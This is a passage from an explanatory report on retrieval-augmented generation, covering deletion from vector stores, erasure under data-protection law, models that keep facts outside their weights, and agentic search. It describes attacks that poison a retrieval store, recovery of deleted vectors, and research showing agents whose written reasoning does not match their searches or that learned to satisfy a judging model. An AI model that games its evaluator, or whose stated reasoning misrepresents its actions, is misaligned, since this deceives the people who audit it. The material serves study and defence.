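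Deleting D1 may not make the service forget the 21-day rule. If the generator learned the rule in training, it may still answer "21 days". *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) reports a similar problem in a system that classifies medical images. One design combined an ordinary trained classifier with an editable memory of labelled examples. After the researchers removed a random 10% of the examples from the memory, the system still gave substantial clues about which examples the memory had once contained, because the classifier had learned from them too. A design that relied on the memory alone allowed clean deletion but predicted less accurately.

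Copies are another obstacle, because the 21-day rule might remain in a list of common questions, a model-written summary, a saved answer or last month's backup. It will also remain in the retrieval log. An auditor needs that log to hold the exact words the generator received, even when they include data that someone wants erased. The library could delete log entries after a fixed period, but then it could not reconstruct older answers.

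#### Deleted vectors that stay in the index

The vector index can also keep data that staff think they have deleted. Many vector databases use HNSW, a graph that links each vector to some of its nearest neighbours. A search starts somewhere in the graph and follows links towards the question's vector. Removing a vector would break links that other searches use, so databases often mark it as deleted and leave it out of the results.

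Mukkuzhi and colleagues ran 270 trials on five database systems, and none returned a deleted item, so deletion looks complete to a user. They also argue that a deleted record continues to influence later searches, but their evidence is weak because it compares results before and after deletion. Those results would differ even after perfect erasure, since another document takes the deleted one's place.

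There is better evidence that deleted vectors remain in the index. *Beyond Output Filtering* (2026) examined an index in which 70% of the vectors were marked as deleted. In all 100 queries audited, the search still compared the question with deleted vectors on its way to the live ones. Deletions can also make the remaining documents harder to find. When deletions were concentrated in one region of the index graph, a method that repaired the links found 4.3 to 42.2 percentage points more of the true ten nearest passages than ordinary filtering did.

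In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) tried to recover deleted text from database files. They deleted 500 of 5,000 records from the database ChromaDB and could still extract all 500 vectors. They then used a model that turns vectors back into approximate text. From 98 deleted biographies of living people, it recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places. To check that these details came from the deleted records and not from similar live ones, the researchers also tested 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and recovered something from nine. The method recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, which differ greatly from the text the model was trained on.

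This attack requires access to the files, so an ordinary visitor couldn't carry it out, but a dishonest administrator or someone who found an old backup could. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the vectors and destroying the key on deletion. This reduced recovery to zero, but it works only if no copy of the key survives.

### Hiding a fact by adding a document

An operator can try to suppress something a model should forget by adding documents to the store. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) do this in *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*. For each forbidden subject, such as Harry Potter, they write an entry containing a description of the subject and an instruction to keep it confidential. When a user asks about Harry Potter, the retriever fetches the entry and the model replies that it doesn't know.

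The method succeeded on 99.2% of questions with GPT-4o and 99.5% with Google's Gemini. The rates were about the same after another model reworded the questions. GPT-4o also judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Suppressing five subjects in a small open model took 63 seconds, compared with 4,752 seconds for a method that retrains the model. The store-based method also works on models whose weights the operator can't access.

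But the model still contains the fact, because its weights stay the same. Wang and colleagues assume that users can reach the model only through the retrieval pipeline, so anyone who can bypass the store can still get the fact from the model. The store also now contains a new description of what the operator wanted to remove. This may be acceptable for a copyrighted character, but it would be poorly suited to protecting a private person's medical history.

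### What data protection law asks for

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected (Article 16) and, in some cases, to have their data erased (Article 17). According to *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), an organization that has passed the data to others must also notify them of the correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The European Data Protection Board describes erasure as one of the rights people exercise most often.

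Suppose the library's store contains a notice that names a reader with an unpaid fine, and the reader has a valid claim to erasure. In *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), Germany's data protection authorities (the DSK) see a clear advantage in RAG, because staff can find and delete individual entries in the documents and the vector database. But they describe the handling of people's rights inside language models as largely unsolved, and a separate store does not change what the model has learned.

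A regulator may expect the library to deal with the model too. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights*, the French regulator CNIL applies these rights to AI models as well as training data, unless the model counts as anonymous. It accepts that erasing data from a model is unusually difficult and calls for realistic, proportionate solutions. The extent of this duty is disputed. Graßhoff and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that people can demand full retraining because no other method has a proven guarantee. They also quote CNIL's view that an organization may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much.

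Search engines already offer a weaker remedy: removing a page from the index while it stays on the web. *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten* (2025) contrasts this with machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never encountered the data. Wang and colleagues' confidentiality entries don't meet that aim. Graßhoff and colleagues see little role in erasure for measures that change only a model's input or output, except as an emergency measure when everything else would be disproportionate.

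### Changing the retriever or the collection

Lewis and colleagues could swap collections easily because they embedded both with the same model. The systems that the DSK describes also use one embedding model to turn questions and passages into vectors. Similarity scores between vectors from different models would generally be meaningless.

The earlier example with two coordinates shows why. The question was (0.80, 0.60), D1 was (0.96, 0.28) and D2 was (0.60, 0.80). Suppose D3 is (0.28, 0.96). A new model has learned exactly the same meanings but puts the two coordinates in the opposite order, so the question becomes (0.60, 0.80). If the staff switch models without recomputing the documents' vectors, the scores change as follows:

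| Document | Old model throughout | New question vector, old document vectors |
|---|---|---|
| D1 (new rule) | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| D2 (old rule) | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| D3 (opening hours) | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The opening hours now rank above the new rule, although neither model is faulty. Recomputing all three document vectors with the new model would restore the original scores. Real models differ in far more complicated ways, and many produce vectors with different numbers of coordinates, which the system can't compare at all.

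Changing the embedding model means re-indexing the store by running every passage through the new model. This takes a moment for the library, but at 1,000 passages a second it would take more than ten days for a collection the size of Meta AI's Sphere, which has 906 million passages. Lewis and colleagues left their document encoder unchanged during training to avoid re-indexing. Operators also have to keep the original text, because they can't reliably compute the new vectors from the old ones.

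Settings chosen for one collection may not suit its replacement. The DSK advises choosing passages that contain complete units of meaning, and an embedding model trained on the language of the documents. One-sentence passages suit a library's lending rules but would split up a court's reasoning. Instructing the generator to prefer the newest document works for the library but could mislead a lawyer, since a recent article doesn't overrule an older judgment. After replacing the store, the operator should test the whole system again, even if the software reports no errors.

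### Planted documents

Anyone who can write to the store, including an attacker, can change the answers. Zou and colleagues demonstrated this in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). As Fasolino describes it, adding a few crafted passages to a store can steer a system towards an answer the attacker chose. The attack works only if the retriever selects the planted passage and the generator uses it. If the passage reaches the context for half of the relevant questions and the generator repeats it in 40% of those cases, the attack works on 20% of the relevant questions.

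Fasolino measured only the generator's part by altering passages after retrieval, using simple rules to change a name or number or insert a "not". The small Llama model received three passages for each question.

| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Answers repeating the false detail | Answers that declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
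| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The first column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly from unaltered passages, while the other two cover all answers. The attacks were much better at destroying correct answers than at replacing them with a chosen falsehood. The model often refused to answer, and it repeated the false detail less often when all three passages were false than when two were. Because there were so few distinct questions, the true rate behind the 72.0% could plausibly be anywhere from 51.5% to 92.0%. Whole passages written to support one lie would probably work better than these crude edits.

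A rise in refusals is not a reliable sign of tampering, because the same model refused every question when its passages were true but irrelevant. Nor does a refusal show that the model has recognized the tampering, since in 57.6% of the answers that repeated a false detail, it also declined to commit to an answer.

The usual database protections help here. The DSK recommends limiting access to each part of the store and avoiding documents from unknown or untrustworthy sources. An operator can also require a second person to approve changes and keep earlier versions, so that staff can see who changed D1 and restore it. These measures protect the store, but Fasolino's attacker could instead tamper with a cache between the retriever and the generator. Staff would then find nothing wrong with D1 and would need to compare it with the exact text in the log to detect the tampering.

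### The open web as a store

When a system searches the open web, outsiders can add to its store without breaking into it. Many now write pages hoping that AI systems will cite them, a practice known since 2023 as generative engine optimization. Google regards it as ordinary search engine optimization, and much of it is ordinary marketing. The business is also growing. Profound, a startup that helps brands stay visible in AI answers, raised $96 million in February 2026.

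A company that wants attention has different motives from an attacker, but both write text for a retriever to find and a generator to repeat. If a hotel's website calls the hotel the quietest in town and an AI system repeats this with a link, the citation may be both well supported and faithful, but the reader has still received an advertisement. Checks on support and causation can't detect this because they don't cover who wrote the source or why.

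According to the DSK, an operator that draws on outside sources must check that it may lawfully use them and that they are suitable and accurate, and systems that include a web search regularly fail to meet these requirements. The operator also can't correct outside sources itself. If a travel blog gives the wrong loan period for the library and an AI search service repeats it, the staff can publish the right rule more prominently, ask the blogger for a correction or report the error to the search company, but they can't edit the blog.

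## Models trained to keep facts outside their weights

Deleting a document from the retrieval store doesn't remove what the generator learned in training, and a trained model can often recall the same fact in several ways. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found that for most of the facts it examined, at least two different sets of layers were each enough to produce the answer. Several research groups have therefore tried to keep facts out of the weights from the start, by training models to rely on a store for them.

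### Mixing two predictions

The simplest design adds the store to an ordinary language model. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a store with one entry for every token in a body of text. Each entry pairs a vector for the preceding words with the token that came next. To predict a token, the system turns the text so far into a vector, finds the 1,024 nearest entries, and gives their next tokens more probability the nearer they are. It then mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

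p = λ × p_store + (1 − λ) × p_model

Suppose the library's service has written "You can keep a book for" and λ is 0.4. If the store gives "21" a probability of 0.9 and the model gives it 0.2, the combined probability is 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48. Three quarters of the 0.48 comes from the store, and the staff can look up the entries responsible. If they delete those entries and no other neighbour continues with "21", the probability falls to 0.12.

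Khandelwal and colleagues used a model with 247 million parameters and measured its perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain. Lower is better. Training on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia gave a perplexity of 19.59, and training on 3 billion gave 15.17. The model trained on 100 million tokens reached 13.73 when it could retrieve from a store of the 3 billion. On a new kind of text, retrieval helped less than training did. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books. Adding a store of books cut this to 20.47, but a model trained on books reached 11.89.

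The store's share is exact, but it describes only the final sum. The other term still draws on everything in the weights, and the same network produces the vectors that select the neighbours. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of the improvement without any retrieval, by combining two of the model's internal representations. An answer of 20 tokens draws on 20,480 neighbours, far more than anyone would read. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) tested these models on questions that require combining several facts, and the models failed even with perfect retrieval.

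### Retrieval during pretraining

*REALM* (2020) made retrieval part of the model's main training. The system hides words in a sentence, fetches documents that may help, and predicts the missing words. Given "Books may be borrowed for ___ days", fetching D1 makes "21" easier to predict, so training reinforces that choice of document. The generator started from BERT, an already trained language model, according to the survey *Augmenting LLMs with Knowledge* (2023). So it began with whatever facts BERT had learned.

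*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch et al., 2021) describes RETRO, the DeepMind system that Drexler cited for performing comparably to GPT-3 with far fewer parameters. RETRO searches a store of 2 trillion tokens for text similar to what it is processing and feeds the matches into the network's layers. The researchers also added retrieval to models that had already finished ordinary training, and those performed well too, so the benefit doesn't depend on keeping facts out of the weights. Both systems still reward the model for predicting facts correctly, so retrieval weakens the pressure to memorize them but doesn't remove it. Deleting a document from the store wouldn't change what the model's weights already encode.

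### Sorting the training text by licence

Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, collected 228 billion tokens of public-domain and permissively licensed text, such as court decisions, old books and open-source code, and trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on all or part of it. They kept copyrighted and private text, including news, recent books and emails, out of training and put it in a separate store. The model used this text by mixing its own predictions with ones drawn from the store, as Khandelwal and colleagues had done.

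On eight kinds of text that mostly fell outside its training, the main model's average perplexity was 19.0 without the store and 12.0 with it. Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on riskier text, averaged 11.3. Results varied widely by kind of text. SILO beat Pythia on news (8.0 against 12.0) but did much worse on books (17.4 against 12.6). Putting retrieved text into the prompt, as ordinary RAG does, lowered the average only to 16.9. Most of the remaining gap with Pythia came from the model's own part of the mixture, which had learned from a narrow range of text. Both kinds of retrieval also made the system much slower.

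To test removal, Min and colleagues measured how well SILO predicted each Harry Potter novel with and without the other six in its store. Average perplexity was 12.9 with those novels, 16.5 after their removal, and 17.4 with no store, so removing them cancelled 80% of the store's benefit. This is a stronger form of deletion than ordinary RAG offers, because the model had never trained on the novels. But a licence covers a text, not the facts in it, and the online discussions in the model's training data may have included facts about Harry Potter.

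### Hiding facts from the training loss

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, separated individual facts from the text around them. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model marks facts in the training text and copies them into a database, each as an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Napoleon, birth date, August 15, 1769".
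2. The new model trains on the marked text, but its training loss leaves out the values.
3. In use, the model writes a query such as "Napoleon, birth date". Software inserts the value of the closest match, and the model continues writing.

In symbols, the loss is

L = −Σ_{t∉M} log p(x_t | x_<t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is the text before it, and M is the set of positions that hold looked-up values. If a model gives "21" a probability of 0.1, ordinary training adds −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3 to the loss and adjusts the weights to reduce it. If the position of "21" is in M, the token adds nothing to the loss, so training doesn't push the model to memorize the number.

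Zhao and colleagues extracted 54.6 million facts from about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. In biographies written by their largest model, with 382 million parameters, a reference source supported 31.9% of the statements, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size and 34.0% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Scores on five tests of language understanding stayed about the same. With the database switched off, the model still completed 38.5% of simple factual statements, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary model. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

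*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor published in July 2026, trained a model with 360 million parameters on Wikipedia and 90 billion tokens of web text. The model's store holds free-form pieces of text, each linked to a source document, and the largest version of the store has 2.2 billion entries. The table gives the model's scores, in percent, with a store of 240 million entries from Wikipedia.

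| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, store off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| T-REx (completing a statement) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore (biographies) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Feldman and colleagues take the drop between the last two columns as evidence that facts have moved from the weights to the store. Comparing the last column with the ordinary model is a better test of what the training kept out of the weights. On SimpleQA the ordinary model could recall almost nothing, so there was little to keep out. On TriviaQA the new training halved what the model could recall, while on T-REx the model still reached about two thirds of the ordinary model's score.

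Some of these completions are easy to guess. In one T-REx item, the model must supply the word after "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", which is "actor". The program that marks facts probably missed others, since it missed 19 of 723 in a check. The best-known facts are the hardest to keep out of the weights because they appear most often. If the program misses each mention independently at that rate, 2.6%, it has a 93% chance of missing at least one mention of a fact that appears 100 times.

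Both teams tested deletion on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. After they deleted the entries for 5% of the data, a statistical test found no significant difference between the model and one that had never learned the deleted facts. Deletion is easier to achieve on TOFU than with real facts because no other text mentions the invented authors. A real fact may appear in other entries or remain in the weights, and Co-LMLM falls back on its weights when nothing in the store is similar enough to its query.

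Co-LMLM seems to use the text it retrieves. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, it made 45 errors. In 32 of these it retrieved the wrong text, in 12 it failed to look up what the question asked for, and in only one did it misuse a correct entry.

Co-LMLM's higher accuracy comes with searches that are harder to inspect. Zhao and colleagues' model writes its queries in words, but Co-LMLM searches with a vector taken from its internal state, so a reader can see which entry came back but can't read the query. A version that Feldman and colleagues trained to write its queries as English questions scored 7.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 21.7% for the version with vectors.

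### Training a model to ignore what it remembers

Another approach, which takes less compute, leaves the facts in the weights and trains the model to disregard them. In *OCC-RAG*, Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues (2026) took two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and trained them further on about 3.25 million synthetic questions, each with passages. The models learned to quote their evidence or decline to answer.

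The researchers then tested the models on passages that contradict common knowledge. The larger model's memorization ratio, the measure Longpre and colleagues introduced, was 5.0%, compared with 8.3% for the original Qwen3 model when it also reasoned before answering. Accuracy on these passages rose from 70.4% to 81.4%. Accuracy on HotpotQA, which requires combining documents, stayed at 60.9%, while larger Qwen3 models reached about 70%.

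This training changes how a model uses its memory but leaves the memory's contents the same. When a passage stated that Charles de Gaulle was elected the first US president in 2022, the model named him as the first president.

### Knowledge needed to look things up

Specific facts are the easiest to move out of the weights. Zhao and colleagues put the date and place of Napoleon's birth in the database, but left in the weights the general knowledge that he had a mother who gave birth to him somewhere. Results from other designs fit this division. Khandelwal and colleagues' store helped most with names, facts and nearly repeated sentences. *Memorizing Transformers* (2022), which gives a model an external memory of earlier text, found the largest gains on rare words such as proper names, citations and function names in code.

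A model needs other knowledge before it can search. When asked who directed *The Photo*, Co-LMLM retrieved a cinematographer and a photographic magazine, apparently because it matched the word "photo" rather than the film. A store could define words, but the model would need to understand the words in the definitions. The store can only partly replace the model's own ability to judge sources. An entry could record that a certain website publishes satire, but the model would have to recognize satire on sites without entries.

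### Whether skill can do without fact

One argument for storing facts separately is that weights have limited capacity. *KARLA* (2026) cites an estimate that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, Co-LMLM's 360 million parameters could hold 720 million bits, or about a third of a bit for each entry in its largest store. Small models may also learn to reason from comparatively little text. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact model that performed strongly on mathematics tests after training on only 40 billion distinct tokens. The paper suggests pairing such a model with a separate store of facts, but this combination has not yet been built.

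Some skills can be written down too. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) stores reasoning procedures and retrieves them when a model faces a problem. The results were mixed for a model that had probably trained on similar material, so retrieval may help less once the procedures are in the weights.

The opposing argument is that expertise consists of facts and principles that a person has absorbed. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) compares a store to a lookup table, which returns saved answers, and an expert to a function, which can also handle new cases. A chess grandmaster in an unfamiliar position reasons from principles rather than copying a move from the most similar game. *The Memory Paradox* (2025) similarly argues that students who look up every arithmetic fact may never develop the intuition to spot errors. These comparisons with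 people are suggestive, but they don't establish how much a language model has to memorize.

Experiments on models support the argument more directly. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, then gave them retrieval stores of different sizes. On multiple-choice questions, retrieval improved accuracy more for larger models with more training. Below about five training tokens per parameter, retrieval was not an effective substitute for further training. They conclude that even with better retrieval, models still need capacity in their weights, especially for reasoning. They tested only one simple retrieval method, so a better one might shift this threshold.

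The evidence fits the view in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) that recall and reasoning lie on a continuum and most tasks need both. Small models can be trained without many specific facts and still do nearly as well on basic language tests. But those tests are too easy to reveal damage to advanced skills. The experiments also haven't shown that a model could become good at law or medicine if most of the field's facts were hidden during training.

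### Why leading models still learn so many facts

A general model has to answer questions on almost any subject, even when no store covers the subject or the search fails. Recalling a fact is also faster than looking it up. If the pattern Singh and colleagues found continues at larger scales, broad training also helps a model use retrieved passages better.

Hiding facts would complicate training. Feldman and colleagues marked the facts in 90 billion tokens, while developers of large models train on trillions. Developers also usually train a model further after pretraining, which changes its internal vectors and can mean they no longer match the store's index. Feldman and colleagues leave that problem for future work.

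Large models also have less need to save space. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold about 900 bits for each of Co-LMLM's 2.2 billion entries. Developers who want to save space can separate memory from reasoning without making the memory readable. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) trains a memory apart from the main model and finds that adding parameters to the memory can be more efficient than adding them to the main model alone. But that memory is another neural network, so the library's staff could not find and correct the loan period in it any more than they could in the generator's weights.

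## Searches that the model plans for itself

The library's service has so far been a fixed pipeline, with one query, one ranked list and one answer. In agentic search, the model writes the queries, opens files or pages, discards results and decides when to stop. Developers call a model that works this way an agent. They call the software that runs its searches and returns the results a harness.

### One search in several steps

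*A-RAG* (Du, Xu et al., 2026) distinguishes agentic search from preset workflows, in which a model searches several times but follows steps a developer chose in advance. Its agent can search for keywords, search by meaning, or open a chunk of about 1,000 tokens. The searches return only short extracts, so the agent has to choose what to read in full. With GPT-5-mini on the multi-document questions of MuSiQue, a single vector search gave 52.8% accuracy and the full agent 74.1%. An agent with only vector search reached 66.2%, so more than half of the gain came from letting the model plan its own searches.

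Suppose the library's service can use grep, a tool that lists every line containing a given string. A visitor asks how long they can keep a book.

| Step | What the agent does | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for "loan period" | D2: "Loan period 14 days, rules of 2019" |
| 2 | Notes that the 2019 rules may be out of date and searches for "borrow" | D1: "From January 2026 books may be borrowed for 21 days" |
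| 3 | Stops and answers "21 days (D1)" | |

A fixed pipeline would have answered from the outdated D2 after step 1. The agent reached the correct answer because it took D2's date into account. D2 therefore helped cause that answer, although its text supports a different one.

### Why some coding agents gave up the index

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally searched a vector index of the user's code, but its developers switched to letting the model use grep and glob (which finds files by name) as often as it needed. Boris Cherny, one of those developers, said in Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a podcast episode from May 2025, that the index worked "pretty well" but the new method "outperformed everything". He based this judgement on some internal benchmarks but "mostly vibes". The other reasons for the change were that an index drifts out of date as programmers edit the code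 and has to be stored somewhere that an attacker might reach. However, the new searches are slower and use more tokens.

Cline, the maker of another coding agent, also refuses to index its users' code, because code is interconnected, changes constantly and is often confidential. *Why I stopped using RAG for coding agents and you should too* (jxnl.co, 2025) quotes a Cline developer as the company's "number one advocate against using RAG". These developers use "RAG" to mean a prebuilt vector index, but their agents still fetch passages from a separate store and answer from them.

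Dropping the index also helps people who want to inspect or correct the system. An edit takes effect at the next search, and a deleted file leaves no vectors behind. If grep finds nothing, a reader knows that no line in the searched files contains the search string, whereas a vector search usually returns the nearest passages even when none is relevant.

Other companies kept their indexes or added new ones. Cursor reports that adding semantic search to grep made answers to questions about code 12.5% more accurate, with the largest gain in collections of at least 1,000 files. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026), adding semantic search let its agent finish tasks in 2% less time with no change in quality. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* suggests that retrieving some material in advance and letting the agent explore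 further may suit fields where documents change less often, such as law and finance.

### Grep and vector search compared in agents

Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, compared the two kinds of search on 116 questions about long conversation histories. They tested ten pairings of a model and a harness. Depending on the condition, the harness either showed the search results to the model directly or wrote them to a file that the model had to open. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the pairings.

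| Model and harness | Vector, shown directly | Grep, shown directly | Vector, in a file | Grep, in a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Chronos | 62.9 | 86.2 | 72.4 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex CLI | 75.9 | 93.1 | 67.2 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 83.6 | 93.1 | 81.9 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 75.0 | 76.7 | 79.3 | 68.1 |

When the results went directly to the model, grep beat vector search in all ten pairings, by 1.7 points (two questions) to 23.3 points, but vector search won in five of the ten when the results went to a file. The harness mattered about as much as the search method. With results sent directly, replacing grep with vector search lowered the score by 11.3 points on average, while moving the same model to another harness changed its grep score by an average of 11.7 points in either direction.

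A second experiment by Sen and colleagues, which varied the amount of irrelevant conversation, makes grep's lead less certain. With the full histories, and results again shown directly, vector search won in five of nine pairings. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 94.0% with grep, compared with 76.7% in what appears to be the same set-up in the first experiment. That unexplained 17.3-point difference is larger than eight of the ten gaps between grep and vector search. Chronos also began every run with 15 vector results, so its grep agents did not rely on grep alone. The questions often asked for exact dates, counts and preferences, which suits literal matching, and the researchers don't claim that grep is better in general.

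Two other comparisons disagree, partly because they changed more than the search method. *Keyword search is all you need* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) tested an agent that had only keyword tools. On five sets of documents, the agent's answers were on average 91% as correct as those of a vector pipeline, though it did better on company filings. But the agent could search repeatedly and the pipeline couldn't, which may have made up for a weaker search method.

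*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) compared two agent-based systems on 720 questions about code, using four models. Agents with a vector index answered 65.2% correctly. Agents that delegated a grep search to a second agent answered 46.2% correctly, at more than twice the cost per correct answer. Of the delegating system's failures, 41.8% occurred at the hand-off between the two agents, so the result is evidence against delegation at least as much as against grep.

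An organization that wants readable searches therefore has no general reason to expect grep to be less accurate, but it should test the whole system, including the harness, on its own questions.

### Guesses that become queries

Suppose the library's agent remembers the old rule. It searches for "14 days", finds D2, and answers "14 days (D2)". Every step is readable, and the cited document supports the answer. But the agent never looked for any other loan period, so it never opened D1.

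Agents need parametric knowledge to search well, as when the agent in the earlier trace thought of trying "borrow". *AgentIR* (2026) describes agents using this knowledge to infer likely search targets. The danger is that an agent will guess the answer and look only for confirmation.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested for this with BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. Without any tools, six models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, and the best model answered 44.5%. The average fell to 6.2% when the models searched a fixed collection from which the researchers had removed every document that supported the answer.

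The researchers also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. In more than half of the queries, it came from the model's own reasoning rather than a retrieved document, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds. When a search did return supporting evidence, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. The researchers conclude that agents largely use search to check what they already believe.

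Some of this evidence can be read more mildly. A query for "borrow" would presumably count as starting from the model's reasoning, although it doesn't guess at the answer. The fall from 26.1% to 6.2% is bad for accuracy, but an agent that drops a remembered answer when it finds no support for it is at least relying on the documents. The altered collection also contained misleading documents, which may have led agents to wrong answers.

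The researchers wrote 335 questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions. Agents seem to search much better when they already know something about the answer, and they may know nothing about a rule that the library changed last month.

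*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that agents seldom succeed on memory alone. On 366 questions where some agents retrieved the key evidence and others didn't, those that retrieved it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. However, an agent that remembers the answer knows what to search for, so it is more likely to find the evidence. The study can't separate skill at writing queries from prior knowledge, a limitation stated in the paper.

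Designers can reduce the role of memory by having a less knowledgeable model write the answer. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models on 3,869 questions without giving them documents. DeepSeek answered 36.65% correctly and Qwen3-32B 18.58%, so the paper used Qwen to write the final answers. This limits what Qwen can add from memory, but a separate agent still chooses what to search for.

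### Whether the stated reasons match the searches

Many agents write out their reasoning before each query, so a reader can see more than a list of searches. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) checked whether this reasoning fits what the agent does. For each search, a judging model assessed whether the query followed from the reasoning before it, and whether the reasoning afterwards properly used the results. A simpler check was whether the final answer appeared in the last piece of reasoning. The table shows how often two agents with seven billion parameters passed each check.

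| Agent and test | Query follows from reasoning | Reasoning uses results | Answer appears in reasoning | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, Natural Questions | 93.5% | 68.5% | 80.8% | 48.0% |
| Search-R1, HotpotQA | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% | 43.3% |
| DeSA, Natural Questions | 62.7% | 25.5% | 57.5% | 46.8% |
| DeSA, HotpotQA | 25.6% | 16.0% | 48.5% | 42.4% |

Search-R1's written reasoning is a good guide to why it issued a query, but a poorer guide to how it used the results. DeSA was almost as accurate as Search-R1 but did much worse on all three checks, so high accuracy doesn't show that the reasoning is worth reading.

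Training can also damage the reasoning without affecting the answers. Developers trained another version of Search-R1 with an extra reward for correct formatting. Its accuracy on Natural Questions was 48.8%, but its reasoning used the search results only 24.1% of the time. It often moved to the next query without discussing what it had just found.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues propose VERITAS, a training method that rewards the agent for using search results in its reasoning. Across seven tests, the share of reasoning that used the results rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. When they applied the reward from the start of training, that share reached 76.6%, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They think the model had learned to satisfy the judge rather than explore other ways to search.

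The researchers call all three properties faithfulness, but their checks compare one text with another and don't test whether one caused the other. An agent that remembers "14 days" could write "I should confirm the loan period" and then search for "14 days". The query would fit the stated reason, but a reader wouldn't learn where the number came from. The agents were also small, and larger ones may behave differently.

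### What the log has to hold

A fixed pipeline's log needs one query, one ranked list and one prompt, but an agent's log needs every query, all the results, and the context at each step, because the context keeps changing. Anthropic describes several ways to keep the context from filling up. The harness can delete old search results or have the model summarize its work so far. A sub-agent may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The log can therefore include a passage that was not in the context when the model wrote its answer.

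In the library, a sub-agent might read D2 and report "Loan period: 14 days", leaving out "rules of 2019". The main agent would then have no reason to search again. Most of the hand-off failures that Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues found were silent like this and ended in a fluent, confident, wrong answer. An auditor needs the sub-agent's log as well as the main agent's to find such a mistake.

Some agents now write small programs to run their searches. With *OpenSaC* (2026), a program can run several searches, merge the results and filter them without returning every intermediate result to the model. If the log contains only what the model saw, nobody can tell what the filter removed. If it also contains the program and the intermediate results, a reader can rerun the filter to check it, which isn't possible when a model ignores a page based on an unwritten decision.

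Even a simple log can correct a user's false impression of how an agent searches. In *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, a Cursor user's settings panel described the code as "100% indexed", but the user found only greps and file reads in the agent's logs.

But even a complete log doesn't explain the agent's choices. It can show that the agent read D2 and stopped, but not whether it stopped because D2 seemed reliable or because D2 agreed with its memory. Testing this is harder than in a fixed pipeline, because removing a passage can change all the searches that follow. In the first library trace, removing D2 just before the agent writes its answer would probably have no effect, since D1 is still in the context. Removing D2 from the store and starting again might stop the agent from finding D1. An auditor needs both tests to learn what affected the writing and what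 affected the search, respectively.

The second test also needs many runs, because agents don't always take the same steps. If an agent has a 90% chance of repeating each step, it will repeat a whole ten-step search only about 35% of the time.

### Whether agentic search is easier to inspect

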